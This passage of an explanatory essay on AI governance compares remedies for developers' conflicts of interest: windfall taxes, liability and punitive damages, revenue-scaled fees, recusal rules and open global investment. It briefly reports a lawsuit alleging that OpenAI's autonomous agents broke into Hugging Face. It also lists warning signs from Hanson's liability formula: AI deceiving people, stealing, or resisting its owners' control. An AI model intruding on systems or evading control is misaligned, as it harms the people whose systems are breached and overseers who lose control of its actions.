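Only the third arrangement makes caution more profitable, because it takes most of the profit that made the risk worthwhile. Setting the threshold would be difficult, and a developer could avoid the tax by spending its profits on larger training runs, which would speed up the work that worries people. Revenue is also hard to predict. The US tax on windfall oil profits, in force from 1980 to 1988, raised about $80 billion instead of the expected $393 billion, mostly because the oil price fell.

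Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed a voluntary version in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Before they knew who would succeed, companies would promise to give away part of any profit above a threshold such as 1% of the world's output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. The promise would cost today's developers nothing unless AI transformed the economy.

Amodei's reply to Calvin mentions a more immediate gift, a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. This shares some of the gains, but the other shareholders have the same incentives as before, and the fund also gains when the share price rises.

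### Making developers pay for harm

Liability directly addresses the risks that developers impose on other people. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants "robust legal liability" alongside regulation because the public bears the consequences of developers' decisions. A class action over the Hugging Face break-in may be an early test of such liability. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against computer intrusion, and argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously.

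A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If such accidents happened 100 times as often as a $20 trillion disaster, an extra $200 billion for each would make developers pay, on average, for the disaster too. A $2 trillion company could afford one such payment, but perhaps not two in the same year.

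The economist Robin Hanson set out a formula for such damages in *Foom Liability* (2023):

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed minimum, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident. The signs include an AI that improves itself, deliberately deceives people, steals or resists its owners' control, and an owner that fails to monitor it. With M at $1 million, F at 2 and five warning signs, the developer would owe $320 million for $9 million of harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the scheme might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

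Nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, so any multiplier would be partly a guess. Heavy damages would also give developers a reason to hide their accidents. Such a liability law would therefore work best alongside evaluators who have access inside the company and must by law report what they find.

### Charging large developers more

Scaling compliance costs to revenue would remove the gain from driving out competitors. In the earlier example, the leader gained because a $4 billion testing bill closed three small rivals. Suppose the leader sells $60 billion a year and each rival $10 billion. If all four shared the total cost of $16 billion in proportion to sales, each rival would pay about $1.8 billion and stay in business. The leader would pay about $10.7 billion and win no new customers.

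Companies pay the Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million to review a typical new medicine. A small company can have the fee waived on its first application, but the medicine still has to pass the same review. Under a similar rule for AI, a small developer would pay less but its models would still be tested, because a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model. The leading developer would have much less financial reason to support this rule than one that charged small rivals the full amount.

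### Shareholding and recusal

Officials who write or enforce these rules can have conflicts of their own. Federal law makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to work on a matter that would affect their finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. They can usually still work on it if they hold no more than $15,000 of shares in a listed company involved, and diversified funds do not count. The president and vice-president are exempt, and other officials can get waivers, as David Sacks did. Members of Congress do not have to recuse themselves, and they can trade shares as long as they report the trades within 45 days and do not use inside information.

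These rules matter more now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares. Congress could apply them to its own members and publish every waiver granted for a decision about AI. But strict rules would exclude some of the people who know most, because many experts have worked for a developer and kept their stock. The government already makes selling easier by letting officials who must sell postpone the tax on their gains.

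A statute or contract would have to cover outside evaluators, because they are not government officials. The rules that Congress imposed on auditors in 2002, after Enron collapsed, are a reasonable model. Independent directors, rather than managers, hire a listed company's auditor. The partner in charge must change every five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. AI evaluators could face a longer wait, because one job offer from a developer may be worth more than years of an evaluator's pay.

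Recusal works badly inside AI companies. If everyone at Anthropic who owned stock stepped aside from decisions about releases, hardly anyone who understood the models would be left. Removing the stock might not be enough either, because power and the wish to be first can also bias decisions. Sam Altman received no shares in OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, yet under his leadership the company had competed as hard as any of its rivals.

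### Giving more people a stake

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop the most powerful AI under government regulation, with their shares open to investors around the world. This would spread the investors' interest widely instead of removing it. Governments could choose to buy shares for their citizens. Bostrom thinks existing owners would resist this less than nationalisation. He also sees a safety advantage, because a dangerous project would need the support of both the company and its host government, while a state project would need only the government's.

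Spreading ownership could also bring shareholders' interests closer to the public's. The long delay described earlier would cost the owners of a $2 trillion company about $20 billion a year and save the public $100 billion. If eight billion people owned equal shares and suffered the damage equally, the delay would cost each of them $2.50 a year and save them $12.50, so everyone would vote for it. But someone who owned 1% of the company would lose $200 million a year to avoid the same $12.50 of damage.

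On these figures, anyone with more than $1,250 of shares would be worse off with the delay. In an open market, such people would own most of the stock, and companies usually assign votes per share rather than per person. Small investors who bought shares in Anthropic's listing gained a financial interest in the company but no real control. A government fund that bought shares for every citizen would distribute them more evenly, though it would bring back the state's own conflict of interest.

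Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, objects that the proposal legitimises a huge windfall for founders and early investors, who would already own most of the companies' value when new investors bought in. He believes these people have made the world less safe by building AI companies, and finds it hard to accept that they should receive extraordinary wealth or extra influence over the future. Rewarding them could also encourage people to take similar risks with the next dangerous technology.

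Bostrom replied that economies rarely match financial rewards to a person's effect on catastrophic risk, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating wealth earned under existing rules. He suggested that society could show disapproval by giving these people less moral credit. Governments could also tax the largest fortunes more heavily, perhaps by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well below 100%.

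That addresses the complaint about fairness better than the one about incentives. Losing ten points of a trillion-dollar gain would discourage very few founders. A law that made developers liable for the risks they create would address more of Wei Dai's objection, because early investors would keep their wealth only if their companies turned out to be safe.

### Which conflicts would remain

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | Conflict it leaves |
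| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benefit status | Directors' fear of being sued for caution | Directors' own shares |
| Anthropic's trust | Investors choosing most of the board | Founders and staff can overrule it |
| OpenAI's foundation | Investors' control over releases | The foundation profits from them too |
| Embedded evaluators | Managers' control of information | Evaluators need the company's permission |
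| Licensing | Managers judging their own models | Regulators may depend on the industry |
| White House accord | Managers checking their own controls | Companies choose their auditors and can ignore the accord |
| Windfall tax | The reward for extreme gambles | Ordinary pressure to compete |
| Liability | Profit from harm to other people | Disasters too large for anyone to pay for |
| Fees scaled to revenue | Profit from driving out rivals | Neglect of costly safety work |
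| Recusal and shareholding rules | Officials' and evaluators' personal gain | Ambition, loyalty and hopes of a later job |
| Open investment | The gap between owners and the public | Large owners still hold most of the votes |

Several of these remedies need Congress, which has not passed a frontier AI law, but the companies could adopt others themselves. Anthropic could give its trustees direct power to halt a release, as OpenAI's committee already can, and extend that power to the use of models inside the company. OpenAI could move its committee's power to people whose charity does not own OpenAI shares. Both companies could pay for evaluations through a common pool and let someone else choose their evaluators.
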